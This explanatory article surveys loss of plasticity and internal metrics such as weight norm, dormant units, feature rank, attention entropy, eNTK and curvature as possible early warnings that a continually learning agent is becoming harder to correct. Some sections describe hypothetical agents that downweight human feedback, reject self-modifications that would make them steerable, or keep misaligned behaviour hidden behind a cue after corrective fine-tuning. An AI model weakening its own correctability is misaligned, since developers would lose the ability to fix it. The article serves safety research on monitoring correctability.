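# Internal metrics that could warn that a continually learning agent is becoming harder to correct

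## Why an agent that keeps learning might stop responding to correction

Loss of plasticity is the decline, over long training, of a neural network's ability to learn new things. Researchers have observed it in image classifiers, simulated robots and small language models, and have proposed various internal signs of it, such as the number of inactive units or the overall size of the weights. It matters for AI safety because developers mostly correct an AI system's behaviour by training it further. If a long-trained agent has become hard to change, this training may achieve less than it once did, and the agent's everyday performance might not show this. A metric that detected the decline early would let developers act while correction still works.

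### Training, and training that does not stop

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers, and the strength of each connection between units is called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes training as adjusting these strengths when the model makes mistakes. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on some set of examples. Training lowers the loss through many small updates called gradient steps. In each step, the training program calculates the gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest, and moves all the weights slightly the opposite way. Individual steps are noisy because the program normally estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples.

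Fine-tuning is further training of a model after its main training, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset. Corrective training is fine-tuning that aims to remove an unwanted behaviour or instil a wanted one. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one moment. Developers can return to it if later training goes wrong. They can also measure plasticity without changing the agent, by briefly training a copy of the checkpoint on a test task, seeing how fast it learns, and then discarding it.

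Most models in use are no longer being trained. Developers usually train a large language model on a large general dataset, fine-tune it, and freeze its weights before release (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, 2024). In continual learning, training instead continues as new data or tasks arrive, without restarting from fresh weights. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), even agents that run continuously now adapt mostly through retrieval and stored state, such as experience buffers and skill libraries, rather than through gradient steps. So the worry is chiefly about agents that developers might build next, and perhaps also about models that a developer repeatedly fine-tunes from the same weights.

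### Four failures that are easy to confuse

Suppose an agent that looks after a company's servers has picked up the habit of deleting log files without asking. Its developers collect a thousand examples of the agent asking first and fine-tune it on them. The habit could survive the fine-tuning for different reasons.

An agent might stop responding to correction because it has lost plasticity. The gradient steps run as normal, but the training loss falls slowly or hardly at all, and the same would happen with new material unrelated to the correction. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a network as having lost plasticity if it cannot optimise its objective as effectively as a randomly initialised network could. Under this definition, the loss of plasticity need not be permanent, since a network can pass through a region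 of weights where learning is slow and come out again. Plasticity here means trainability, though other researchers also use the word for how well a network does on fresh examples after training.

Catastrophic forgetting is nearly the reverse problem. The correction works and the agent starts asking before it deletes, but a month of training on other tasks then erases the new behaviour because the weights change too easily. A network can have both problems. Most research on continual learning has dealt with forgetting.

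Whether an agent is corrigible depends on its disposition. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four conditions, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) still uses as its starting point. A corrigible agent must tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, avoid manipulating or deceiving its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself. An agent that conceals its deletions so that nobody thinks to retrain it is not corrigible, even if its weights are highly plastic, while an agent that welcomes every correction could still change very little.

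Correctability, the outcome developers care about, is how much lasting, generalising change a fixed amount of corrective training produces. Any of the other failures can lower it. An agent that has lost plasticity does not learn the correction, an agent prone to forgetting does not retain it, and an agent that is not corrigible may obstruct the training or behave well only during it.

Soares and colleagues wrote in 2015 that with the AI systems of the time "one can simply stop the system and modify it arbitrarily". Developers who hold a neural network's weights can still stop it and change any weight, but they can rarely tell which weights to edit by hand. In practice they modify the network through more gradient training, which loss of plasticity makes less effective. They can always start again from fresh weights, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing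 a leading system from scratch in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers can therefore still correct a network that has lost plasticity, but doing so cheaply is hard.

### The 2024 demonstration

Around 2000, psychologists noticed something like loss of plasticity in the small networks they used, and several later machine-learning papers hinted at it. In August 2024, Dohare and colleagues published a much longer and cleaner test in *Nature*. They turned ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, into a sequence of tasks. In each task, the network had to tell apart two of 1,000 classes, such as cats and houses. It trained on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times, and was tested on 200 more before moving on to a new pair of classes. The network kept its weights from one task to the next, except those feeding its two output units, which the researchers reset to zero.

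The tasks stayed equally difficult on average, so falling accuracy could only mean that the network was getting worse at learning. Its accuracy reached up to 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it had fallen to about the level of a linear network, the simplest kind of model, or lower, at every step size shown. In the team's preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Guessing would give 50%, so the network was still learning something, but it had lost the advantage of its depth.

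Two further experiments extended the result. In the first, an 18-layer network learned to recognise images from 5 classes, then 10, and so on up to 100, and the researchers compared it at every stage with a fresh network trained on the same classes. The older network did better at first, fell behind after 40 classes, and ended 5% less accurate, which is a mild loss. The loss was more severe in the second experiment, in which a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). It used PPO, an algorithm that developers also use to align language models with human feedback. Although its surroundings never changed, the robot improved for about 3 million time steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million it failed in every episode.

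In these networks, many units had gone dormant and the activations used fewer independent directions. The weights in the robot's network had also grown steadily. The proposed metrics measure changes like these. Dohare and colleagues also found that penalising large weights, or continually reinitialising a few little-used units, could largely prevent the decline, so the decline comes from standard training methods, not from neural networks as such.

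It is unclear how far this carries over to a modern agent, because the ImageNet network was tiny and its tasks changed abruptly. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, found that plasticity loss depends heavily on that abruptness and that benchmarks with sudden switches may exaggerate it. Lyle and colleagues had already found that, in networks trained to memorise random labels, replacing 1% of the labels at a time did little harm, while replacing large fractions at once did a lot. However, *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports plasticity loss in language models of 5 million to 314 million parameters, even when the mix of training data stayed the same. The loss appeared later in the larger models. Leading models are far larger still, and it remains unclear whether their training runs are long enough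 for the loss to appear.

### The case for a teachable learner

None of these experiments involved correcting bad behaviour. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) make the most developed argument that plasticity is a safety matter. They consider self-modifying agents, which can alter the components that govern their own later learning and decisions. They point out that safety tests examine what such an agent does now, but its long-run safety depends on the learner that will exist after its next hundred changes to itself. They call an agent *teachable* if, after any sequence of self-modifications it is allowed to make, it can still absorb new human information, including corrections and revised constraints, and act on it.

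Two further definitions do most of the work. *Corrective leverage* is the degree to which a bounded corrective intervention produces a generalising change in the learner, as opposed to a local patch or no real change. This is very close to correctability. *Structural incorrigibility* is the condition of an agent on which correction no longer works because it has lost the capacity to learn from it, with no hostile intent required. The name is a little awkward, since such an agent might tolerate every attempt to alter it. (If its own edits brought the condition about, though, it has broken the fourth of the 2015 requirements.)

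An agent could stop responding to correction in several ways. It might lose its internal representation of a concept such as consent or deception because the concept earned no reward, and then treat corrections that depend on that concept as noise. Its update rule might change so that feedback from people counts for less and less while task reward counts as much as before. The part of the agent that approves self-modifications might come to reject any that would make the agent easier to steer. If the agent's capacity grows far beyond what a limited set of corrections can constrain, it can also fit those corrections as special cases without changing its general policy. Wang, Dorchen and Jin suspect that ordinary optimisation tends to make agents less responsive to correction, because where corrections tend to lower an agent's expected utility, a change that weakens future corrections raises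 it.

The argument is mostly conceptual. The paper adds a toy classification experiment, which it does not present as validation at the scale of leading systems, and cites loss of plasticity as the phenomenon's empirical analogue. The analogy is imperfect because the plasticity loss that Dohare and colleagues measured makes the network worse at learning anything, which someone watching it take on new tasks would notice. The agent in the update-rule example keeps learning its tasks well and loses only its responsiveness to correction. A general plasticity metric might detect the first problem but would quite possibly miss the second.

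Wang, Dorchen and Jin distinguish self-modification from continual learning, which also studies systems that adapt over time. They concede that some self-modifications can be described as continual learning, but argue that the field typically treats the learning mechanism as fixed or governed by an outsider, whereas in a self-modifying agent the mechanism itself can change. For example, a procedure that reinitializes idle units is ordinary continual learning while the developer controls it, but becomes a safety problem once the agent can bypass it or choose when to run it.

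That reply works for agents that rewrite their own learning machinery. For an agent that keeps training under a procedure its developers control, the objection seems largely right, and if so, the field's measurements apply directly. But continual-learning benchmarks measure how well a network learns the next task, and a correction must also last and carry over to situations outside the corrective data.

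### From a metric to a warning

The claim that an internal metric could warn of failing correctability is really a chain of claims, each of which an experiment could refute:

1. The metric tracks plasticity, so that checkpoints with worse readings learn new tasks less well.
2. Plasticity on ordinary tasks tracks the response to corrective data.
3. The reading worsens early enough for developers to do something about it.

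Most research has focused on whether metrics track plasticity, but researchers don't always define plasticity the same way. Some measure the speed of learning, others the performance after a fixed training budget. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) uses the k-step gain, which is the starting loss minus the expected loss after k gradient steps, divided by the starting loss. If 100 steps take the loss on a task from 2.0 to 1.5, the gain is 0.25. Dividing by the starting loss keeps the comparison fair to a checkpoint that is already good at the task and has little left to improve. The gain depends on both the checkpoint and the task, and the same checkpoint can improve a lot on one task and not at all on another.

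Because of that dependence on the task, results from ordinary tasks may not carry over to corrective data. A network might learn new image classes slowly and still pick up a simple change of manner within a few training steps, or the reverse. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) warns that corrective fine-tuning may become ineffective in models that can no longer update their representations, but also that too much plasticity may make alignment unstable. It notes that nobody had systematically studied how plasticity and alignment interact when a model alternates between aligned and misaligned training data.

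An internal metric can serve as a warning only if it changes before corrections begin to fail. Performance is a poor early signal, because in the ImageNet experiments a well-tuned network typically improved over the first tasks before it declined, and the simulated robot improved right up to its collapse. A reading that dips and recovers, which Lyle and colleagues' definition allows for, would produce false alarms. With enough notice, developers could return to an earlier checkpoint, apply a remedy that restores plasticity, or make a planned correction sooner.

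Even if the whole chain holds, a good reading does not guarantee that a correction will work, because correction can fail in a fully plastic network. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws, which made the model misbehave on topics far removed from programming. They then fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, and misaligned answers to the standard test questions almost disappeared. Such answers were about ten times as frequent when a system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure-code training. The rate was still only 0.41%, so the correction had greatly reduced misaligned answers, but the original model gave none.

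Dubiński and colleagues did not measure plasticity, but a model that changes this much in two successive rounds of fine-tuning does not seem to have stopped learning. The bad behaviour more likely survived because the corrective data consisted of ordinary chat, which did not evoke the behaviour that the coding cue brings out. Gradient steps reduce the loss on the training examples. If the model already answers those examples well, there is little loss to reduce, so the weights tend to change little. The model can then still behave badly when the cue appears, even if every plasticity metric looks healthy.

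## How the main metrics are calculated and what each one measures

Developers can compute all the proposed metrics from a checkpoint, but some also require data. The weight norm requires only the weights. To count dormant units or measure feature rank or attention entropy, developers also have to run inputs through the network. The gradient norm and the measures of curvature depend on the loss, so they require labels (the right answers) for those inputs as well. For a language model in ordinary training, the label is the next piece of text.

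### Weight norm and the effective learning rate

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Two weights of 3 and 4 have a norm of 5. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* instead reports the average absolute size of all weights and biases outside the embedding layers (the tables that turn words into numbers), which for the same two weights is 3.5. Calculating either version takes one pass over the saved model file. The norm rises with the number of weights, so it is useful mainly for comparison with the same network's earlier values.

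The best-understood way for large weights to slow learning involves normalisation, a step in most modern networks that rescales a layer's signals to a standard size. If a layer's output goes straight into this step, doubling all the layer's weights changes nothing downstream, because the normalisation cancels the doubling. The layer is then called scale-invariant, meaning that f(cw) = f(w) for its weight vector w and any positive number c. Only the direction of w matters, so a gradient step changes the normalised output only by turning w.

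The size of each training step is the size of the gradient multiplied by a number called the learning rate, η. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) shows that in a scale-invariant layer, the effective learning rate is η/‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the norm (length) of the weight vector. Doubling the norm halves the gradient, because the same small change turns a longer vector less. The step is then half as large and the vector twice as long, so the vector turns only a quarter as far. For example, if a step of 0.1 turns a vector of length 1 by about 6 degrees, the corresponding step for a vector of length 2 is 0.05, which turns it by about 1.4 degrees.

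A larger weight norm lowers the effective learning rate less under Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients. Because of this division, the step doesn't shrink with the gradient, so the effective learning rate is η/‖w‖ and doubling the norm only halves it. The language models in *Can Scale Save Us* were trained with a version of Adam, but the halving rule is only approximate for them because their design normalises the input to each block of layers, not the output.

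Weight growth can greatly reduce the effective learning rate during ordinary training. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reports that it caused a tenfold drop over the first 50 passes through the data in training without weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. Under the square rule, the norm has to grow only about 3.2 times to cause a tenfold drop.

In a network without normalisation, large weights increase the gradients instead of shrinking them. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, trained small image networks on random labels and drew new labels 500 times. As the weights grew, the gradients of the normalised network shrank, while those of the plain network rose to unstable sizes, and both networks did worse on later tasks. When the researchers rescaled the normalised network's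 weights to their original norm after each task, the network kept learning as well as a fresh one. The rescaling did not change the network's outputs, so this kind of slowdown does no damage to what the network has learned, and developers could in principle undo it without altering the agent's behaviour.

A falling effective learning rate is not always bad. Many training recipes lower the learning rate on purpose, and the same team found that some reinforcement learning agents need the unplanned decline to learn parts of their task.

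Large weights might also do harm by saturating attention heads and other components, so that their outputs barely respond to further changes. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss*, Lyle and colleagues point out that a network whose units have all saturated passes no gradient back, so its weights stop growing. The norm can therefore level off just when the network has become untrainable. Weights may also grow at different rates in different layers, which a single norm for the whole network conceals.

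### Dormant units

A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced the usual definition of dormancy, in a study of agents that learn to play Atari games. For each unit, take the average absolute activation over a sample of inputs, and divide it by the mean of these averages across the layer:

score of unit i = (average absolute activation of unit i) / (mean of those averages over the layer)

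A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. The metric is the share of dormant units in the network.

Suppose a layer has four units with average activations of 2, 1, 0.99 and 0.01. The layer's mean is 1, so the scores are the same four numbers. One of the four units is dormant at a threshold of 0.01, and none are at a threshold of zero. Thresholds vary widely between studies. *Can Scale Save Us* uses 0.01, while Wang and colleagues use 0.1.

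The score is relative to the layer's mean, so dividing every activation in the layer by 100 changes no score. But if only the first unit's average rises from 2 to 200, the layer's mean rises to 50.5 and the second and third units' scores fall to about 0.02. At a threshold of 0.1, those two units now count as dormant, although their own activations haven't changed.

Dormancy matters because inactive units are unused capacity, and some may never become active again. How serious the problem is depends on the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's summed input into its output. ReLU, long the standard choice, passes positive inputs through unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones, so its slope is zero for negative inputs. If a ReLU unit's input is negative for every example, no gradient reaches its incoming weights, and it stays inactive unless changes elsewhere in the network shift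 its inputs. Researchers call such a unit dead. With ReLU, a score of exactly zero means the unit was inactive for every input in the sample.

GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use, has no flat region of exact zeros. At an input of zero, its output is zero but its slope is one half, so a unit whose inputs stay near zero scores as dormant even though gradients still flow through it. Such a unit adds little that a linear network could not do, because GeLU is almost a straight line over that narrow range. A unit with strongly negative inputs also scores as dormant, but it is close to dead in the ReLU sense, and the score does not distinguish the two cases. *Can Scale Save Us* therefore treats dormancy in its GeLU models as a sign that a unit contributes comparatively little, not that it is inactive.

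Even under ReLU, a dead unit may recover if the network normalises the layer's signals just before the activation function. Each unit's input then affects the scaling of all the others, so a small gradient reaches the dead unit through them. Lyle and colleagues show this in their paper on normalisation, and add that an optimiser like Adam, which compensates for small gradients, may take steps large enough to reactivate the unit.

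Dormancy also misses some units that have stopped being useful. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of tanh, an activation function that levels off at 1. A tanh unit with large inputs always outputs nearly 1 and passes back almost no gradient, but it scores well because its activation is high. A ReLU unit with only positive inputs also scores well, although it just copies its input. *Disentangling the Causes* calls units that have become linear in this way "zombie units".

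The calculation takes little compute because it needs only one forward pass, in which the network processes the inputs without any training. *Can Scale Save Us* used 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens (word pieces), or about half a million tokens. The choice of inputs matters more than the number, because a unit that responds strongly to only one input in a hundred has a low average. For example, a unit that responds only to dangerous requests would probably look dormant on everyday traffic.

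The fraction of active units sounds similar to the dormant share but can give quite different figures. *Plasticine* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for testing remedies for plasticity loss, defines it as the share of units with an activation above zero on a given input. A healthy ReLU unit is off for many inputs, so an active fraction of one half need not be alarming, whereas a dormant share of one half would be.

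### Feature rank

Feature rank detects redundancy that a count of dormant units misses, such as two units that always rise and fall together. To calculate it, researchers run a sample of inputs through the network and record the activations of the last hidden layer in a matrix, with one row per input and one column per unit. Singular value decomposition then splits the matrix into independent patterns and gives the strength of each, called its singular value. Strictly, the rank is the number of singular values above zero. In a trained network hardly any are exactly zero, so researchers need a rule for discounting the small ones.

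The effective rank uses every singular value but gives faint ones little influence. Divide each singular value σᵢ by the sum of them all to get its share pᵢ, then calculate

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If k patterns are equally strong and the rest are absent, the result is k. The 99% energy rank is the smallest number of patterns, counted from the strongest down, whose squared singular values add up to at least 99% of the total for all patterns.

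For example, a layer might have singular values of 8, 1 and 1. Their shares of their sum are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which give an effective rank of about 1.9. Their squares are 64, 1 and 1, and the first two make up only 98.5% of the total, so the 99% energy rank is 3. The layer has therefore lost more than a third of its directions by effective rank but none by energy rank.

If the strongest pattern grows from 8 to 20 while the others stay the same, the effective rank slips to about 1.4. The energy rank falls from 3 to 1, because the strongest pattern now holds 99.5% of the energy. The drop in energy rank might look like a sudden collapse on a monitoring chart, even though the two weaker patterns have not changed.

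The names are also inconsistent. Klein and colleagues use "effective rank" for a third rule, which counts the fewest singular values needed to make up 99% of the total of all of them, without squaring. For singular values of 20, 1 and 1, the count is 3. Yuan and colleagues call this rule the "stable rank", a name mathematicians normally give to a different quantity. A reader who compares ranks from two papers has to check the formulas first.

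The suspected mechanism is that a layer with few directions gives similar activations to inputs that differ in important ways. Klein and colleagues explain this for an agent that estimates how good each situation is. If two dissimilar situations produce nearly the same features, the final layer will struggle to give them different values, because it can only weight and add those features. In corrective training, the two situations might be one where deleting a file is fine and one where it isn't.

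Low rank can also be harmless, since a network that only has to tell two classes apart needs few directions. A large constant offset in the numbers a network has to predict can also lower the measured rank. In *Disentangling the Causes*, networks trained on such targets encoded the offset along a single direction much larger than all the others, which also makes training harder. The rank can't exceed the number of inputs in the sample, so 50 inputs give little information about a layer with thousands of units. Computing the rank takes only a forward pass and one matrix decomposition.

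### Attention entropy

The metrics for older networks don't cover attention heads, which are components of transformers, the networks behind current language models. For each position in a text, an attention head computes weights that determine how much information it takes from each earlier position. The weights add up to 1. Their entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the i-th weight, and it measures how widely the head spreads its attention.

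When a head can attend to four positions, equal weights of 0.25 give the largest possible entropy, ln 4, or about 1.39. Weights of 0.985, 0.005, 0.005 and 0.005 give about 0.09, which is 7% of the maximum. *Can Scale Save Us* calls a head collapsed if its average entropy is below 10% of the maximum and lazy if it is above 90%. The average covers 512 Russian sequences and leaves out the first 255 positions of each, where a head has few positions to attend to.

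Both extremes may reduce what a head contributes. A lazy head mostly averages over the whole text, so it supplies almost the same information whatever the query. Other researchers have linked very low entropy to unstable training. These cut-offs are conventions, though, and a collapsed head is not necessarily broken. A head that always attends to the previous word is useful despite having almost no entropy. Many heads also place most of their weight on a special token at the start of the text. Because the metric is an average, a head that is sharply focused at half the positions and diffuse at the rest can have a normal score.

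Calculating attention entropy takes only a forward pass, but it requires reading every attention weight, about two million per head in a 2,048-token sequence. Its link to plasticity is also the most tentative. *Can Scale Save Us* notes that no research on plasticity loss had directly studied lazy and collapsed heads.

### The empirical neural tangent kernel

Suppose one small training step raises a network's output on one input. The step changes weights that the network also uses for other inputs, so its outputs on those move too. The empirical neural tangent kernel, or eNTK, is a table that records this influence for every pair of inputs in a sample. The entry for inputs i and j is

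Kᵢⱼ = ∇f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xⱼ)

Here ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the network's output on input i, a list of how much a slight change in each weight would change that output. The dot product multiplies two such lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A large sum means the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way, while a sum of zero means small weight changes can adjust one output without disturbing the other.

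The rank of this table shows how many independent adjustments the network can make to its outputs. At one extreme, the table has zeros except on the diagonal, so each output can change by itself and nothing the network learns about one input carries over to another. At the other extreme, all the entries are equal. *Disentangling the Causes* gives the example of a network that multiplies its input by zero and adds a learnable constant. Its table has rank 1 because the network can only raise or lower all its outputs together.

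Such a restriction can stop learning entirely. For a squared-error loss, the drop in loss from one small step is roughly proportional to the sum of rᵢKᵢⱼrⱼ over all pairs of inputs, where rᵢ is the current error on input i. Suppose there are two inputs and all four entries of the table K are 1. If both outputs are too low by 1, the sum is 4 and the step reduces the loss. If one is too low by 1 and the other too high by 1, the terms are 1, −1, −1 and 1, so the sum is zero and the step has no effect. A table with ones only on the diagonal has rank 2 and gives a sum of 2 in both cases.

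Some corrections require an agent to become more cautious in one situation without changing its behaviour in a very similar one. For example, developers might want an agent to ask before it deletes log files but keep clearing temporary files without asking. If the agent's eNTK has collapsed to nearly equal entries, training it to ask in the first case will tend to make it ask in the second as well.

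The eNTK takes much more computation and memory than the metrics above, because it needs a separate gradient for every input and each gradient has one number per weight. For a model with 314 million weights, the gradients for 64 inputs, the sample size Lyle and colleagues used, would fill about 80 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Wang and colleagues calculated the 99% energy rank of the eNTK for a network with two hidden layers of five units each, but left it out for their digit classifier. A classifier with ten outputs has ten gradients per input, so its kernel is not directly comparable with the single-output version. A language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary, which was 151,680 in *Can Scale Save Us*, so whoever calculates the kernel has to choose which outputs to include. The kernel also describes only the next small training step, and it changes as training proceeds.

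### Gradient norm

The gradient norm is the square root of the sum of the loss gradient's squared entries. Computing it takes one backward pass, which ordinary training also performs at every step. The norm seems clearly linked to plasticity, because gradient descent does not move the weights when the gradient is zero.

But the gradient also vanishes when a network has learned the task. Wang and colleagues therefore define gradient strength as the squared gradient norm divided by the loss, the same divisor they use for the k-step gain. A checkpoint with a gradient norm of 0.2 and a loss of 0.04 has a strength of 1. Another with a norm of 0.4 and a loss of 1.6 has a strength of only 0.1. Its gradient is twice as large, but its loss is 40 times as large, so the gradient is much weaker relative to how much the network still has to learn. They multiply gradient strength by the gradient's reliability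 across batches to get optimization readiness.

Large gradients can be as bad a sign as small ones. Klein and colleagues describe a feedback loop in some reinforcement learning agents, in which large errors produce large gradients, which enlarge the weights, and the larger weights produce still larger errors. They also note that the usual norm squares each entry, so a few extreme values can dominate it, and a sum of absolute values may be more informative. In scale-invariant layers, the gradient shrinks simply because the weights have grown, so a rising weight norm and the resulting fall in gradient norm are not independent warnings.

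### Curvature

Curvature describes how the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. The Hessian matrix holds this information for every pair of weights. For a model with 314 million weights, it would have about 10¹⁷ entries, so researchers summarise or approximate it.

Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. When sharpness is high, training needs a small learning rate. If the loss along one direction is ½λw², where λ is the curvature, each gradient step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. With a learning rate of 0.3 and a curvature of 10, the factor is −2, so every step overshoots the minimum and lands twice as far away on the other side. A learning rate that worked early in training can therefore fail later if sharpness has increased.

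Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, argue that sharpness is too coarse because it describes only one direction. They measure the rank of the Hessian, using the 99% rule without squaring. They propose that a network loses directions of curvature as it trains, which leaves it fewer directions to explore when a new task begins. They say they don't know why these directions are lost.

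The two measures can worsen together. For example, if the curvatures in four directions change from 5, 5, 5 and 5 to 100, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the sharpness rises from 5 to 100 while the rank falls from 4 to 1.

Sharpness takes less computation than rank, because iterative methods can find the largest eigenvalue without writing out the Hessian but do not efficiently estimate the many middling eigenvalues that determine the rank. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore approximate the Hessian from the loss gradients of individual examples. They take the dot product of every pair of gradients and find the rank of the resulting table, which for 128 examples is only 128 by 128. This rank cannot exceed the number of examples, so they report it as a fraction of that maximum and watch for relative decline. In a test on a network small enough for the exact calculation, the approximation was most accurate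 over the first few tasks, when plasticity loss set in. It became less accurate later but still followed the trend. The approximation is not guaranteed to capture the true curvature in other networks.

This shortcut closely resembles the eNTK. Both are tables of dot products between gradients of individual examples, but the shortcut uses gradients of the loss, while the eNTK uses gradients of the output. For a network with a single output, each entry in the shortcut's table is the eNTK entry multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to the output for each of the two examples. That derivative is zero for an example the network already fits perfectly, so the example's row in the shortcut's table is all zeros. Part of any difference between the two metrics therefore comes from how well the network already fits the examples, not from its capacity to change.

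Like the gradient, the Hessian depends on the data, so it can change suddenly even when the weights don't. For this reason, Lewandowski and colleagues measure it at the start of each new task. The same metric computed on data the agent has just finished learning would describe the curvature of the loss on the old task instead of the new one.

### Metrics that ignore the labels

Wang and colleagues call a metric label-agnostic if it depends on the inputs and the weights but not on the target task's labels. The dormant-unit fraction, feature rank, eNTK rank and attention entropy are label-agnostic, as is the weight norm, which depends only on the weights. Gradient norm, sharpness and Hessian rank are label-dependent.

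The distinction matters for corrections because a correction often keeps the inputs and changes the labels. For example, to correct the agent that deletes log files without asking, its developers could fine-tune it on a thousand requests to free up disk space, each labeled "ask first". They could also label the same requests "delete at once". A label-agnostic metric computed on those requests has the same value for both datasets, even though the agent already does what the second one teaches and may find the first very hard to learn. A label-dependent metric can have different values for the two datasets.

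In exchange, label-agnostic metrics are easier to use for monitoring. Developers can log them throughout training, on whatever inputs the agent receives, without knowing what they will later need to correct. To assess correction with a label-dependent metric, developers need corrective examples, so they must have already noticed the bad behaviour or prepared trial corrections in advance. Label-dependent metrics are also harder to interpret in reinforcement learning, which has no fixed labels. Many agents learn from targets that they calculate partly from their own estimates, so a label-dependent metric can change because the targets changed, even if the network is as trainable as before.

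| Metric | Formula | Cost of one reading | Suspected mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | Square root of the sum of squared weights | One pass over the weights, no data | Lowers the effective learning rate in normalised layers; saturates units and attention heads |
| Dormant-unit fraction | Share of units whose average absolute activation, divided by the layer's mean, is at most τ | Forward pass on unlabelled inputs | Unused capacity; dead ReLU units receive no gradient |
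| Effective rank of features | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is each singular value's share of the sum | Forward pass on unlabelled inputs, plus a matrix decomposition | Different inputs get similar features, so the output layer cannot separate them |
| 99% energy rank of features | Fewest singular values whose squares make up 99% of the total of squares | Same as effective rank | Same as effective rank |
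| Attention entropy | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ over a head's attention weights, averaged over positions | Forward pass on unlabelled text, examining every attention weight | Heads that only average, or that fix on very few positions, contribute less |
| eNTK rank | 99% energy rank of the table Kᵢⱼ = ∇f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xⱼ) | One output gradient per input and per output; no labels; very costly for language models | Outputs can only move together, so some combinations of errors cannot be fixed |
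| Gradient norm | Square root of the sum of squared entries of the loss gradient | One backward pass on labelled data | Weights barely move if it is tiny; training becomes unstable if it is huge |
| Sharpness | Largest eigenvalue of the Hessian | Repeated passes on labelled data | Steps overshoot unless the learning rate is small |
| Hessian rank | Fewest singular values that make up 99% of their sum (some researchers square them first) | Exact only for tiny networks; otherwise one loss gradient per labelled example | Fewer directions to explore when a new task begins |

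## What can be proved about metrics and later learning

A label-agnostic metric does not depend on what the network will learn next, so it may be badly misleading for some tasks. Wang and colleagues proved that such tasks exist for feature rank and eNTK rank by constructing a small network with both ranks close to the maximum and a task on which gradient descent cannot reduce its loss.

### A network with high rank that cannot learn

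The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and a single output. In the version with 100 inputs, each input is a list of 100 numbers. Input 1 has a 1 in the first place and zeros elsewhere, input 2 has its 1 in the second place, and so on. Hidden unit 1 has a weight of ½ on the first place and −1 on every other, so its activation is ½ for input 1 and zero for the rest. Units 2 to 98 follow the same pattern, each responding only to its own input. Any further units have a weight of −1 on every place and never activate, so inputs 99 and 100 activate no units. The weights from the hidden units to the output are all zero, so the network outputs 0 for every input.

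The task is to output 1 for input 99, −1 for input 100 and 0 for the others. The loss, half the squared error averaged over the inputs, starts at 0.01. The network is already right on the first 98 inputs, so they contribute no gradient. It is wrong on the last two, but the gradient for an output weight is the error multiplied by the hidden unit's activation, which is zero on both. The hidden units' weights get no gradient either, because ReLU is flat for negative inputs. The gradient is therefore zero for every example, so the weights never change, whatever the learning rate, batch size or number of steps.

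Yet the ranks are close to their maximums. The 98 inputs that still have features produce 98 equally strong patterns, so the effective rank is 98 out of a possible 100. The 99% energy ranks of the features and of the eNTK are also 98, out of a possible 99. If the hidden layer has exactly 100 units, only two are dormant, so the dormant-unit fraction would give no warning either, although the theorem does not cover that metric.

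Wang and colleagues prove that a randomly initialised network, if it is wide enough, will very probably remove nearly all the loss on this task in one step of the right size. About half of its hidden units respond to any given input, so it has features for inputs 99 and 100. The stuck network can still learn some other tasks. If the labels 1 and −1 move to inputs 1 and 2, a single step with a learning rate of 400 removes all the loss, even though the ranks are the same for both tasks.

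Suppose the 100 inputs are the situations an agent meets, and the last two are requests that involve log files. Developers who measured rank over all 100 would conclude that the network was healthy, but their attempt to correct its handling of log files would change nothing. Two inputs out of 100 barely affect a metric computed over the whole sample, yet they may be the only ones on which the agent needs correcting. In this case the developers could find the problem by computing the rank on those two inputs alone, where it is zero. They would need to know which inputs the correction involves, but not the new labels.

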